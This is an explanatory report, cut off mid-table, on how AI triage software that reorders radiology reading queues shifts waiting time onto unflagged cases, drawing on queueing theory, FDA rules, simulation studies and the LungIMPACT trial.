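# Human review of unflagged items when software reorders the queue

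## What reordering does to the items that get no flag

Many organisations use software to decide which items in a queue people should review first. The software scores each item for how likely it is to contain what the reviewers are looking for, and flags those that score above a set threshold. Flagged items move ahead of unflagged ones, even those that arrived earlier, but a person must still review every item. An *unflagged item* is one that the software processed and scored below the threshold, which is not the same as a finding of "normal".

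Most of the evidence on this arrangement comes from radiology, but it also exists elsewhere. On a hospital ward, a monitor sounds an alarm for one patient while the nurses remain responsible for all the others. A benefits agency can score claims for likely error or fraud and send the high-scoring ones to caseworkers first, but someone still has to review the rest.

### Reordering, clearing and marking

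*Reordering* changes the order in which items are reviewed but doesn't remove any. The United States has a regulatory category for software that does this with medical images, called radiological computer-aided triage and notification. The first product in the category was ContaCT, which Viz.ai asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to classify in September 2017. The agency did so in February 2018. According to the FDA's announcement, ContaCT analyses CT images of the brain and texts a neurovascular specialist if it finds a suspected blockage in a large vessel. The agency then added the category to federal regulations in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020).

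Under the current regulation in the online federal code (eCFR), the software notifies a list of clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. It does not point to a location in the image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The hospital's ordinary reading process, which the regulation calls the standard of care, remains the default for all cases. FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software passes on nothing from its image analysis except the triage result and the notification. So a radiologist who opens an unflagged scan gets no report that the scan is clear, but may know that the software processed it without sending an alert, and can draw a conclusion from that.

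Some products in this category leave part of the reordering to people. One is Aidoc's program for spotting free gas in the abdomen, which the FDA (2025) cleared in November 2025. For each suspected case, the program shows a pop-up with a small grey preview and a caption warning that the picture is for prioritisation only. The radiologist then has to open the full scan. The effect on the queue is the same whether the worklist or the radiologist moves the scan. If scans A, B and C are waiting for a single reader and D arrives with a flag, D is read first and the other three each wait one reading longer.

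*Clearing* takes the item out of human review. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. According to Vara, at least one radiologist still reads all remaining examinations. The company also describes a monitoring system that tracks performance at each site and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the signals leave set limits. These are the company's own claims about its product, but they show that whoever proposes clearing has to argue openly that it is safe to leave the items unread, because everyone can see that no one reads them.

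*Marking* happens later, when a person already has the item open. US rules put it in separate categories. One of these in the eCFR, the medical image analyzer, directs the clinician's attention to possibly abnormal parts of an image during interpretation, and the rule excludes triage from its intended use. A neighbouring category covers software that both locates and characterises a finding. Marking does not change the order of the queue, and its risks concern the unmarked parts of the image.

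The three uses can share much of the same technology. Vara, for instance, offers its monitoring system with decision support, independent second reading and autonomous triage. The uses differ in what people do with the score, so staff can easily shift from one to another without deciding to. A radiologist who only glances at a scan because the software didn't flag it is using reordering as something close to clearing, even though the scan is recorded as reviewed. The FDA's 2020 order lists a similar risk for this category of software, that clinicians might use triage outputs for primary interpretation.

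### A thousand items

How many true cases get no flag depends on three numbers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items contain the thing sought, a *prevalence* of 2%. If the software has a *sensitivity* of 90%, it flags 90% of the true cases, or 18 of the 20. If its *specificity* is also 90%, it leaves 90% of the items without the finding unflagged and wrongly flags the other 10%, or 98 of 980.

| | True cases | Items without the finding | Total | Share that are true cases |
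|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 | 15.5% |
| Unflagged | 2 | 882 | 884 | 0.23% |
| All items | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

Predictive values come from the last column. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 15.5%, so more than five in six flags are false. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged items that are free of the finding, here 99.77%.

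The second figure, 99.77%, is correct but easy to misread. A manager who hears that 99.8% of the unflagged items are fine may not realize that the 2 missed cases among them are a tenth of all the true cases. The figure is also weak evidence of the software's accuracy, because 98% of the items were free of the finding before it ran.

The software splits a pile with one case in every 50 items into a flagged pile with about one case in 6 and an unflagged pile with about one in 442. Someone who reads 50 unflagged items a day would see a true case about once every nine working days, and reviewers tend to miss more when cases are rare. The 2 cases left in the unflagged pile are also unlikely to be a random sample of the original 20. It seems reasonable to expect that software misses faint or unusual cases more often and that some of those will be hard for people to spot too, but the table doesn't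 show whether this is true.

The accuracy figures are realistic for radiology. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied an Aidoc program that flags suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, at a single academic medical centre. Its reported sensitivity was 90.6% and its specificity was 89.9%. Clots were much more common than in the example, appearing in 15.0% of the relevant scans. By the same arithmetic, about 778 of every 1,000 such scans get no flag, and about 14 of those contain a clot. That is 1.8% of the unflagged scans, about eight times the share in the table, even though the software's accuracy is almost identical.

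The same radiologists also read many examinations that the program never analysed, including chest X-rays. Clots appeared in only 0.319% of all the examinations in their queue. A chest X-ray in that queue is not strictly an unflagged item, since the software did not process it, but flagged scans still went ahead of it, which delayed the diagnosis of any condition it showed.

Prevalence also explains why flags can look more accurate in a manufacturer's test than they will be in a hospital. In the study behind Aidoc's abdominal program, about 44% of the scans were positive, and the software reached a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 94.6%, against a goal of 80% for each, according to the FDA. At that prevalence, about 93% of flags are right. At the 2% prevalence of the running example, about 26% of the same software's flags would be right, and roughly 1 in every 1,000 unflagged items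 would still be a true case. Testing on a set with so many positive scans is reasonable, because a study needs enough of them to estimate sensitivity, but the resulting predictive values are a poor guide to how many flagged or unflagged items will be true cases in ordinary use.

### Four routes to harm

If one of the 2 unflagged cases belongs to a patient who needs a prompt and correct reading, the arrangement can fail that patient in four ways.

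1. **The case waits too long.** Nobody has done anything wrong. Flagged items keep going ahead of it, 98 of the 116 without good cause, and the reading comes after the point at which it would have helped.
2. **Reviewers pass it over.** Its turn comes, and the reviewer picks something else, perhaps a newer item or a quicker one. The delay then comes from a person's choice, on top of any that the software caused.
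3. **A reviewer reads it and misses the finding.** The review happens and the record shows it as complete. The reader may have given the item less time or attention because it carried no flag, or because the last few hundred like it were normal.
4. **Nobody ever reads it.** The work arrives faster than people can do it, the backlog grows, and the oldest low-priority items drop off the end or sit there indefinitely.

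The next sections cover each route separately, because they need different remedies. Adding a radiologist to the shift, for example, shortens the wait but does not directly stop a reader from taking the lack of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. The routes can also compound, since an item that has waited all day may reach a tired reader who wants to finish the list.

All four outcomes occurred before the software existed. When scans were read in order of arrival, hospitals still had backlogs and radiologists still missed findings. The question for the unflagged items is whether reordering makes any of these outcomes more likely.

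### Why the arrangement looks safe on paper

The argument for safety is that the software removes nothing and a person still reads everything, so a missed flag can at worst leave the patient where they would have been anyway. Aidoc makes this claim in nearly those terms in its submission to the FDA. In the submission's comparison table, the entry on interference with the standard workflow is "No", with the explanation that the program neither removes cases nor lowers their priority.

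That may well describe the program accurately, but it describes the queue accurately only if the readers have time to spare. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan is not reading the next one in line, as the FDA recognises in its order: "Positive notifications may result in deprioritization of review of images from other patients." The FDA lists this as one of five risks, along with failure to prioritise images that do contain findings. It prescribes the same remedy for all five, which is to test the design and provide information in the labelling. Its example of what the testing should show is a shorter time to review for the prioritised images, and it gives no matching measure for the rest.

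FDA scientists have developed ways to calculate the delay. A poster by Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, defines a mean time saving for patients whom the software flags and a mean time delay for those it does not, then combines them into an average over all patients who have the disease. That average is a sensible way to judge the overall effect of reordering, which can be beneficial, as in the running example, where 18 patients move up and 2 move back. Samuelson, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory*, found in simulation that triage software helps most when it prioritises a small subset of a large population in a busy clinic. But the average can be good even when the few patients who move back do badly.

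The claim of safety thus assumes that people read unflagged items as soon as before and as well as before. The first assumption is false whenever reviewers spend time on flagged items that they would otherwise have spent on unflagged ones, and the open question is how long the delay is. The second assumption is about human behaviour, and no rule about the queue can guarantee it. In their model of the Chicago clinic, Thompson and colleagues state that they assume the software does not change how long radiologists take to read. They estimated reading times from the period before the software was introduced because its effect on them was unknown. They report turnaround times only for scans that showed a clot, with flagged and unflagged scans combined.

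Ordinary use may not expose a failure of the second part. In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage programs, from review before sale, and the agency refused on 1 April 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The petitioner argued, among other things, that radiologists readily notice changes in such software that could affect safety, since they look at the images themselves. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that an individual patient's true disease state may not be known until after the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. The same difficulty applies to the 884 items. If a radiologist reads one of the 2 true cases and misses the finding, the hospital's records show a completed normal report, as they do for the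 other 882, and the error may stay there until the patient comes back.

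## How priority scheduling shifts waiting time onto unflagged items

Departments can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how much reordering delays unflagged items. Most can measure the quantities the calculation requires. The basic result comes from Cobham (1954), who worked out the average waits for a line in which urgent units go first in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, using messages on a crowded communication channel as the example.

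### One reviewer and two kinds of item

Suppose one reviewer handles a steady flow of items that arrive at random times. The reviewer always finishes the current item before opening another. The next item is the oldest flagged one, or the oldest unflagged one if no flagged items are waiting. Waiting time is the time from an item's arrival until the reviewer opens it. Turnaround time also includes the time spent reading it.

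Three quantities determine the average waits. The *utilisation*, r, is the share of the reviewer's working time needed to handle all arriving items, and r1 is the share needed for flagged items alone. When a new item arrives, the reviewer still needs an average time of W0 to finish whatever is already open.

The derivation adds up the work that a newcomer has to wait for, as Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, does in a set of lecture notes. It relies on Little's law, by which the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate times their average wait. If flagged items wait W1 minutes on average, it follows that the flagged items in the queue hold r1 × W1 minutes of reading at a typical moment. A new flagged item waits for the open item and for the flagged items ahead of it:

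W1 = W0 + r1 × W1, so W1 = W0 / (1 − r1)

An unflagged item, with an average wait of W2, has more in front of it. It waits for the open item (W0), the flagged items already in the queue (r1 × W1), the unflagged items already in the queue ((r − r1) × W2), and the flagged items that turn up during its own wait (r1 × W2). The last two terms add up to r × W2, and the first two add up to W1, so:

W2 = W1 + r × W2, so W2 = W0 / ((1 − r1) × (1 − r))

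If the reviewer took items in order of arrival, every item would wait W = W0 / (1 − r), by the same reasoning. Unflagged items therefore wait 1 / (1 − r1) times as long under priority scheduling.

The same ratio also follows from a more intuitive argument. Whatever the order, an arriving item has W minutes of work ahead of it on average. While the reviewer clears that work, new flagged items take up a share r1 of the time, leaving 1 − r1 for the work that was already there. If r1 is 0.11, 95 minutes of work takes about 107 minutes to clear.

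### The running example in minutes

Suppose the 1,000 items take an average of 5 minutes each to read, and the reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. Under this distribution, an open item always needs another 5 minutes on average, however long the reviewer has already spent on it. W0 is then 5r minutes, where r is the chance that the reviewer is busy. The software flags 116 of the 1,000 items, so r1 is 11.6% of r.

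| Utilisation | Share of items flagged | First in, first out | Flagged items | Unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 11.6% | 25 min | 4.6 min | 27.7 min |
| 0.95 | 11.6% | 95 min | 5.3 min | 107 min |
| 0.95 | 40% | 95 min | 7.7 min | 153 min |

A utilisation of 0.83 corresponds to 10 items an hour, or 50 minutes of reading in every 60, and 0.95 corresponds to 11.4 items an hour. That small increase in arrivals nearly quadruples the common wait. The ratio of the unflagged wait to the common wait barely changes, from 1.11 to 1.12, but because the common wait is much longer, the extra wait for unflagged items rises from about 3 minutes to about 12.

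The last row of the table is more worrying because, when the software flags 40% of items, unflagged items wait nearly an hour longer than they would without it. Flagged items still wait under 8 minutes, so a manager who watches only those waits would see little wrong.

False flags cause most of the added delay in the running example. Perfect software would flag only the 20 true cases. At a utilisation of 0.95, the other 980 items would then wait 96.8 minutes, less than 2 minutes longer than under first in, first out. The 98 items that the software flags wrongly add another 10 minutes. At low prevalence, the wait for unflagged items therefore depends more on the software's specificity than on its sensitivity.

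Reading time also affects the wait, because r1 measures work rather than the number of items. If a flagged item took 10 minutes to read and an unflagged one took 5, flagged items would make up about a fifth of the work instead of a ninth. At the same overall utilisation, unflagged items would then wait 25% longer than under first in, first out, instead of 12% longer.

### Why the time has to come from somewhere

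In the middle row of the table, each of the 116 flagged items waits about 90 minutes less and each of the 884 unflagged items waits about 12 minutes more. Before rounding, the total time saved equals the total time added, at about 10,400 minutes each. This follows from a rule that Kleinrock (1965) proved in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. If you multiply each group's average wait by its utilisation and add up the results, the sum is the same for every scheduling rule in a large class. When items in every group take equally long to read on average, the average wait over all items doesn't change either, so a reordering rule of this kind can only move waiting time from some items to others.

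The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave a very short proof for the case of one reviewer in *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982). If the reviewer swaps two consecutive items, the one that was first waits longer by the other's reading time, and the one that was second waits less by the first one's reading time. When each item's wait is multiplied by its own reading time, one product rises and the other falls by the same amount, the product of the two reading times, so their sum doesn't change. A series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, so the total for the whole queue is the same in every order.

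The law needs three conditions:

- The reviewer is never idle while an item is waiting.
- The order of reading affects neither when items arrive nor how long each one takes to read.
- The reviewer never interrupts a reading to start another.

*An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* proves the law under more general conditions, so arrivals don't have to be random in Kleinrock's sense.

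Reading rooms may well violate the condition on reading times. If radiologists spend less time on scans without a flag, the total work falls and every item can wait less, including the unflagged ones. Waits would then be shorter than the formulas predict, but the improvement would come from quicker reading, which could reduce accuracy. Flags can also increase the total wait if they create extra work, such as dismissing pop-ups.

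### What the average over true cases hides

The average wait over all true cases looks very good. In the running example, 18 true cases wait 5.3 minutes and 2 wait 107, so the average is 15.5 minutes, compared with 95 under first in, first out.

But the 15.5-minute average combines two very different waits. The 2 unflagged cases wait 20 times as long as the flagged ones, and longer than they would have without the software. They make up a tenth of the true cases but account for more than two thirds of the remaining waiting time.

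The average wait for true cases can fall even as missed cases wait longer. Suppose the hospital lowers the software's threshold so that it catches 19 of the 20 true cases but flags 40% of all items. The average falls slightly, from 15.5 minutes to 14.9, while the one remaining unflagged case waits 153 minutes instead of 107. Lowering the threshold may still be the right choice, since it moves one patient out of the slow line, but someone who looked only at the average would not see that the last patient now waits longer.

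### Interruptions, more reviewers and more tools

Some flags come with a text message or a phone call, and the reviewer may stop partway through an unflagged item to deal with them. Queueing theorists call this *preemptive* priority, and *preemptive-resume* if the reviewer later picks up exactly where they left off. At a utilisation of 0.95, interruption would cut the wait for flagged items in the running example from 5.3 minutes to 0.6. Unflagged items would still wait an average of 107 minutes to be opened, and interruptions would then add an average of 0.6 minutes to each. The model assumes that a person can leave a half-read scan and return to it without losing time or forgetting anything.

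Additional reviewers shorten the delay in minutes. Cobham also derived the waits for several servers with exponential service times. If four reviewers share one queue, each at a utilisation of 0.95, the common wait is 22.3 minutes. With reordering, flagged items wait 1.3 minutes and unflagged items wait 25. Unflagged items again wait 12% longer than under first in, first out, but the increase is now less than 3 minutes. Reordering therefore delays unflagged items much less in a large department that pools its reading than it does for an equally busy radiologist working alone on a night shift.

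The conservation law doesn't always hold with several reviewers. Dijkstra's counterexample has two servers and three customers who arrive together and need 1, 1 and 2 units of time. If the servers start with the two short jobs, the long one waits 1 unit, and the weighted total is 2. If they start with the long job and one short job, the other short job waits 1 unit, and the weighted total is 1. But when all items have the same exponential distribution of reading times, as in the running example, the weighted average of Cobham's waits still equals the average wait under first in, first out.

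Adding a second or third tool to the queue increases r1. If three tools each flagged a different 11.6% of the items in the running example, unflagged items would wait 142 minutes at a utilisation of 0.95. An item benefits only if a tool flags it, which is unlikely when no tool is designed to detect the patient's condition.

### The regulator's models

Staff at the FDA have built two programs for calculating such trade-offs. The first, QuCAD, covers one tool that looks for one condition. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) describe the theory behind it, for one or several radiologists, in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. They measure a tool's performance by how much it shortens the average wait for true cases. In the running example, that wait fell from 95 minutes to 15.5. They found the largest savings in busy, short-staffed settings, which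 agrees with the earlier simulations by Samuelson and colleagues.

The FDA added the second program, multi-QuCAD, to its catalogue of regulatory science tools in May 2026. It handles several tools and conditions in one queue. QuCAD always assumes that radiologists interrupt their reading for a flagged case, but multi-QuCAD lets the user choose whether they do. The user also chooses how to order the flagged cases. The program's *priority* protocol puts them all in one line in order of arrival, while its *hierarchical* protocol puts cases flagged for more urgent conditions first.

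In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) used the program to model a queue of two kinds of brain CT scan, read by a single radiologist who takes an average of 30 minutes per scan. Some patients have one of three conditions: a blocked large artery, bleeding under the outer covering of the brain (subdural haemorrhage), or bleeding into the space around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). The researchers took the tools' accuracy from FDA-cleared products. They found no published figures on how common each kind of scan is, so they assumed a split of 30% to 70%.

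They began with a single tool that flagged blocked arteries. Patients with a blocked artery waited less and patients with a subdural haemorrhage waited more, and both effects grew as the clinic became busier. The average time saved for a blocked artery was always larger than the average delay for a haemorrhage. At a utilisation of 0.8, the time saved was greatest when the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without a blockage, and haemorrhage patients were then delayed by less than about 15 minutes. When the tool raised more false flags than this, the time saved shrank and the delay rose towards 50 minutes, so a poorly chosen threshold can make things worse for both groups.

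Adding a tool for subdural haemorrhage turned the delay for those patients into a time saving and made little difference to patients with blocked arteries. From this result alone, one might conclude that adding a second tool fixes the side effects of the first.

The third experiment added patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, for whom there was no tool, and they were substantially delayed. The researchers had ranked this condition as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage in the model, but most of these patients ended up behind the subdural cases because there was a tool for subdural haemorrhage. Using the study's inputs in Cobham's formula at a utilisation of 0.8, without interruption, the average wait for a patient with subarachnoid haemorrhage is about 20 minutes longer than the two hours under first in, first out.

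Even that average includes some subarachnoid patients who moved to the front because the subdural tool, which processes the same kind of scan, wrongly flagged their cases as subdural. When the researchers made this tool less specific, the delay for subarachnoid patients shrank and eventually became a time saving. False flags would be an odd safeguard to rely on, but their effect means that a more accurate tool can leave patients with an untargeted condition worse off.

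The choice between the two protocols made almost no difference to the subarachnoid patients. This fits the formula for W2, which depends on the total amount of flagged work but not on its order. Compared with the other protocol, the hierarchical one shortened waits for patients with blocked arteries and lengthened them for those with subdural haemorrhage.

Mastrianni and colleagues checked their simulations against theoretical calculations and found close agreement in most settings. However, the two formulas they print for the priority protocol without interruption are the ones that normally apply *with* interruption. Under the first formula, if flagged cases were very rare, they would wait almost no time, even when the radiologist was in the middle of another scan. The paper's formulas for the hierarchical protocol, which have the same form as Cobham's, are a better starting point for reproducing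 the results.

A more important limitation is that nobody has confirmed multi-QuCAD's predictions in a hospital, although researchers have compared QuCAD's predictions with hospital records. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that to do this for multi-QuCAD, they would need to know every condition in a reading list, when each case entered the list, and when a radiologist opened it. They also assume that the tools don't change how long radiologists take to read. The substantial delay for untargeted conditions is therefore a prediction of the model, though the mechanism is simple enough that some delay is hard to avoid in a busy queue with one reader.

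### Setting a maximum wait

The most direct way to protect unflagged items is to limit their wait, so that any item that reaches the limit moves to the front of the queue, flagged or not. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues in Hamburg tested such a rule in an early simulation and also reported how long normal images waited. They recorded the timing of 1,408 chest X-ray examinations at a university hospital over two separate weeks. The average turnaround was 80 minutes, and the longest was over 17 hours. They also labelled 600 X-rays for eight kinds of finding to estimate how common each was.

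From these data they simulated 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. A neural network looked for the eight findings, and the simulated worklist ordered the X-rays by urgency, with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) first and X-rays without any detected finding last. The table gives the average turnaround followed by the longest, in minutes.

| Finding | First in, first out | Reordered | Reordered, with a maximum wait |
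|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80.1 / 890 | 35.6 / 1,178 | 38.5 / 979 |
| Congestion | 80.5 / 916 | 45.3 / 2,018 | 47.8 / 1,357 |
| Pleural effusion | 80.5 / 932 | 54.6 / 2,144 | 53.2 / 1,357 |
| Normal | 80.2 / 940 | 113.9 / 2,093 | 114.4 / 1,412 |

Reordering more than halved the average turnaround for pneumothorax, but the longest turnaround rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20. Baltruschat and colleagues attribute this to cases the network missed, which went to the end of the list. For congestion and pleural effusion, the longest turnaround more than doubled. Normal X-rays took 42% longer on average. This increase is much larger than in the running example, probably because only 31% of the X-rays at this hospital were normal, so a large share of the list could go ahead of them.

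The researchers also tried to solve the problem by lowering the network's thresholds until it missed only 5% of cases of each finding, down from 18% for pneumothorax. The longest turnaround for pneumothorax rose further, to 1,293 minutes, probably for the same reason as in the example with 40% of items flagged. The network misses fewer cases but raises many more false alarms, and any case it still misses has to wait behind them.

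The maximum-wait rule worked better, cutting the longest turnaround for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and adding only 3 minutes to the average. The researchers write that the rule "solves this problem", which is fair for pneumothorax but too generous for the other seven findings, whose longest turnarounds were still 40% to 50% above their levels under first in, first out. The rule also did not shorten the wait for the average normal X-ray, since it helps only those that have already waited a very long time.

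A better network than this old one would miss fewer cases, but the scheduling problem would remain. When the researchers simulated a perfect classifier, normal X-rays took 131.5 minutes on average, even longer than with the real network, because false flags no longer moved any of them forward. Each longest turnaround comes from a single X-ray out of about a million, so it shows that extreme waits can happen but gives little indication of how often. The study reports no separate average for the cases that the network missed.

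How much a maximum wait delays flagged items depends on the length of the limit. If it is too short, most items reach it, and the queue returns to nearly first in, first out. In the running example at a utilisation of 0.95, 52% of items would wait more than an hour even without reordering, so at least half of the unflagged items would reach a one-hour limit and compete with the flagged ones for the front of the queue. Only about 5% would wait more than five hours under first in, first out. A five-hour limit would delay flagged items much less, but five hours may be far too long for a patient with a missed clot.

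### Priority that grows with time waited

A maximum wait has no effect on an item until it reaches the limit, then moves it to the front. Kleinrock (1964), in *A delay dependent queue discipline*, proposed a rule that raises priority gradually. Every item starts with zero points and gains more for each minute it waits, at a rate that depends on its group. The reviewer always opens the item with the most points. If flagged items gain 4 points a minute and unflagged items gain 1, an unflagged item that has waited an hour goes ahead of any flagged item that arrived less than 15 minutes ago.

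Kleinrock and Finkelstein (1967), in *Time Dependent Priority Queues*, give formulas for the average waits under this rule. With k for the unflagged rate divided by the flagged rate, and W for the wait under first in, first out, they become:

Unflagged wait = W / (1 − r1 × (1 − k))

Flagged wait = W × (1 − r × (1 − k)) / (1 − r1 × (1 − k))

Setting k to 0 gives Cobham's fixed priority, and setting it to 1 gives first in, first out. The following figures are for the running example at a utilisation of 0.95.

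| Unflagged rate as a share of the flagged rate (k) | Flagged items | Unflagged items | Average over the 20 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed priority) | 5.3 min | 106.8 min | 15.5 min |
| 1/10 | 15.3 min | 105.5 min | 24.3 min |
| 1/4 | 29.8 min | 103.6 min | 37.2 min |
| 1/2 | 52.8 min | 100.5 min | 57.6 min |
| 1 (first in, first out) | 95 min | 95 min | 95 min |

Judged by average waits alone, the rule looks unfavorable. At a ratio of 1/4, unflagged items wait 3 minutes less and flagged items wait 24 minutes more. The conservation law makes this imbalance unavoidable, because the time saved is spread over many more unflagged items.

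The rule can only be justified by its effect on the longest waits. At a ratio of 1/4, no flagged item that arrives during the last quarter of an unflagged item's wait can overtake it, so the items that have already waited longest get the most protection. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how harm increases with waiting. Kleinrock and Finkelstein worked out the best ratio for two groups, assuming that harm rises as a power of a group's average wait. Fixed priority is best if each extra minute does the same harm, but if later minutes do more harm than earlier ones, growing priority does better once utilisation passes a certain level.

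Health services often set targets for long waits rather than average waits, such as requiring that a given share of patients be seen within an hour. Taylor (2023), in *A Stochastic Fluid Model Approach to the Stationary Distribution*, points out that under fixed priority, high-priority groups may easily meet such a target while lower-priority groups miss it. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins therefore returned to Kleinrock's rule in 2014, calling it the *accumulating priority queue*, and derived the full distribution of waits for each group. A hospital can use their results to choose rates that meet every group's target, if such rates exist.

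When the queue is close to capacity, growing priority can leave even flagged items waiting too long. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, proved that if each group gains points at a fixed rate, every group's average wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 1. The waits also become inversely proportional to those rates. Flagged items that gain points four times as fast as unflagged ones would therefore wait a quarter as long, which could still be too long for a stroke patient.

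Under fixed priority, only the lowest group's wait grows without limit. In the extreme case, called *starvation*, low-priority items wait indefinitely because higher-priority work keeps arriving. In the simple model, starvation can't happen while utilisation stays below 1, because the reviewer eventually gets to every unflagged item. Virtamo notes that if utilisation stays above 1, the queues below some priority level grow without bound, while those above it can remain short.

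Oz and colleagues simulated a clinic with three priority groups that used growing priority. When they raised utilisation from 0.7 to 0.999 by adding low-priority patients, all three groups' queues became long, even the most urgent group's. When they then switched to fixed priority, only the low-priority queue was long. They propose combining the two rules by letting the upper groups gain priority faster as the load increases while the lowest group's rate stays the same. This treats the lowest group almost as fixed priority would. It is a sensible way to protect the most urgent patients in a crisis if the priorities are correct. But if the lowest group consists of items that software did not flag, it also contains the cases the software missed, and those cases would lose their protection when the queue is longest.

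## What hospital studies measured when queues were reordered

The queueing formulas predict that in a busy queue, flagged items wait less and unflagged items wait more. Hospital researchers have tested many times whether flagged items wait less. Few have timed the unflagged items, and even fewer can compare those times with how long the items would have waited in the same queue without the software.

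### A randomised trial in England

The strongest evidence comes from LungIMPACT, a trial of chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays taken between July 2023 and December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals. Qure.ai's qXR software checked each X-ray for 29 kinds of finding as soon as it was available.

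The researchers randomised whole weekdays at each site to "on" or "off". On "on" days, the program sent a notification to the worklist for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. On "off" days it sent none. The radiologists and specially trained radiographers who wrote the reports could see the program's findings on both kinds of day. Any effect of those findings on how well they read the X-rays should therefore be about equal in both arms, so the trial tests the effect of reordering alone.

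| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, which is why the typical CT came later than the typical cancer diagnosis. When the researchers counted only CT scans within 14 days of the X-ray, the median time to CT was 8 days in both arms. The diagnosis figures come from 558 people with lung cancer. They are compatible with anything from a 17% shorter time to diagnosis to a 16% longer one, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

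Thirteen hours is a small saving in a process that takes weeks. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, and Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT where needed, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The LungIMPACT team concludes that hospitals using chest X-ray software in this setting should not use it to prioritise worklists.

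If reading a suspicious X-ray 13 hours sooner does not noticeably speed up the diagnosis, reading an unflagged one several hours later probably does not delay it much either. But this applies only to diseases that take weeks to diagnose. The expert reviewers in the trial also counted three cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung) that the program had missed, and a few hours may matter a great deal for a patient with that condition.

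### How the median can fall while the average stays the same

Woznitza and colleagues give the time to report for each arm as a whole, without separating flagged from unflagged X-rays. According to the article, the extended tables break down the main outcomes by site, calendar quarter and sex, and add cancer stage and the agreement between the program and the report. None of these would show how long unflagged X-rays waited, so it is unknown whether reordering the queue delayed them, or by how much.

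A median wait can fall even when reordering saves no time in total, so the 13-hour drop in the overall median does not rule out such a cost. Suppose that five X-rays would wait 30, 40, 47, 50 and 60 hours. The software flags the one that would wait 50 hours and swaps it with the one that would wait 60, so the reader opens the flagged X-ray 40 hours sooner and the other 40 hours later. The waits are now 10, 30, 40, 47 and 100 hours. The median has fallen from 47 hours to 40 and the average is still 45.4, but the longest wait has risen from 60 hours to 100.

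The trial's other summary of reporting time has the same weakness. The researchers compared geometric means, which depend on proportional changes, and found that the geometric mean was 15% lower with prioritisation. In the example, one wait falls to a fifth of its original length while the other grows by only two thirds, so the geometric mean of the five waits drops by about 20% even though the total waiting time is unchanged. The conservation law applies to the ordinary average, which the researchers do not report.

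In the "off" arm, a quarter of the X-rays had a report within 15.8 hours, and three quarters had one within 99 hours. In the "on" arm, those figures were 6.6 and 93.1 hours. Most of the improvement was among X-rays that were already fairly quick, as one would expect if some of them went straight to the front of the queue. The small drop from 99 to 93.1 hours is mildly reassuring, but any large delays to unflagged X-rays would probably be in the slowest quarter, and these figures do not show how long that quarter waited.

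The program also flagged many X-rays. It marked an opacity, an area of the lung that looks whiter than it should, in 19,215 of the 28,261 X-rays where its findings and the report disagreed in some way. Those 19,215 make up a fifth of all the X-rays in the trial, not counting any flagged X-rays on which the program and the report agreed. The researchers classed 11,284 of the marks as false positives. If a reader handled only X-rays like those in the trial and worked close to capacity, Cobham's formula implies that moving a fifth of the work to the front would make the rest wait about 25% longer on average. The real increase could be much smaller, because the same staff also report other examinations and a two-day wait includes hours when nobody is reading.

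Randomising by day may also have made prioritisation appear to save more time than it did. Typical waits were longer than a day, so many X-rays from an "off" day would still have been unread when an "on" day began, and flagged X-rays from the "on" day could then overtake them. This would have lengthened waits in the comparison arm and widened the gap between the arms.

### The cancers that the program called normal

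LungIMPACT includes some times to diagnosis for patients who had lung cancer but whose X-rays were not flagged. In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers grouped all patients with lung cancer from both arms by whether the report and the program had called the X-ray normal. An X-ray counted as abnormal if it had any recorded finding. The last column compares each group's geometric mean time to diagnosis with that of the first group, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

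| Report | Program | Cancers | Median time to CT | Median time to diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 8 days | 38 days | 1 |
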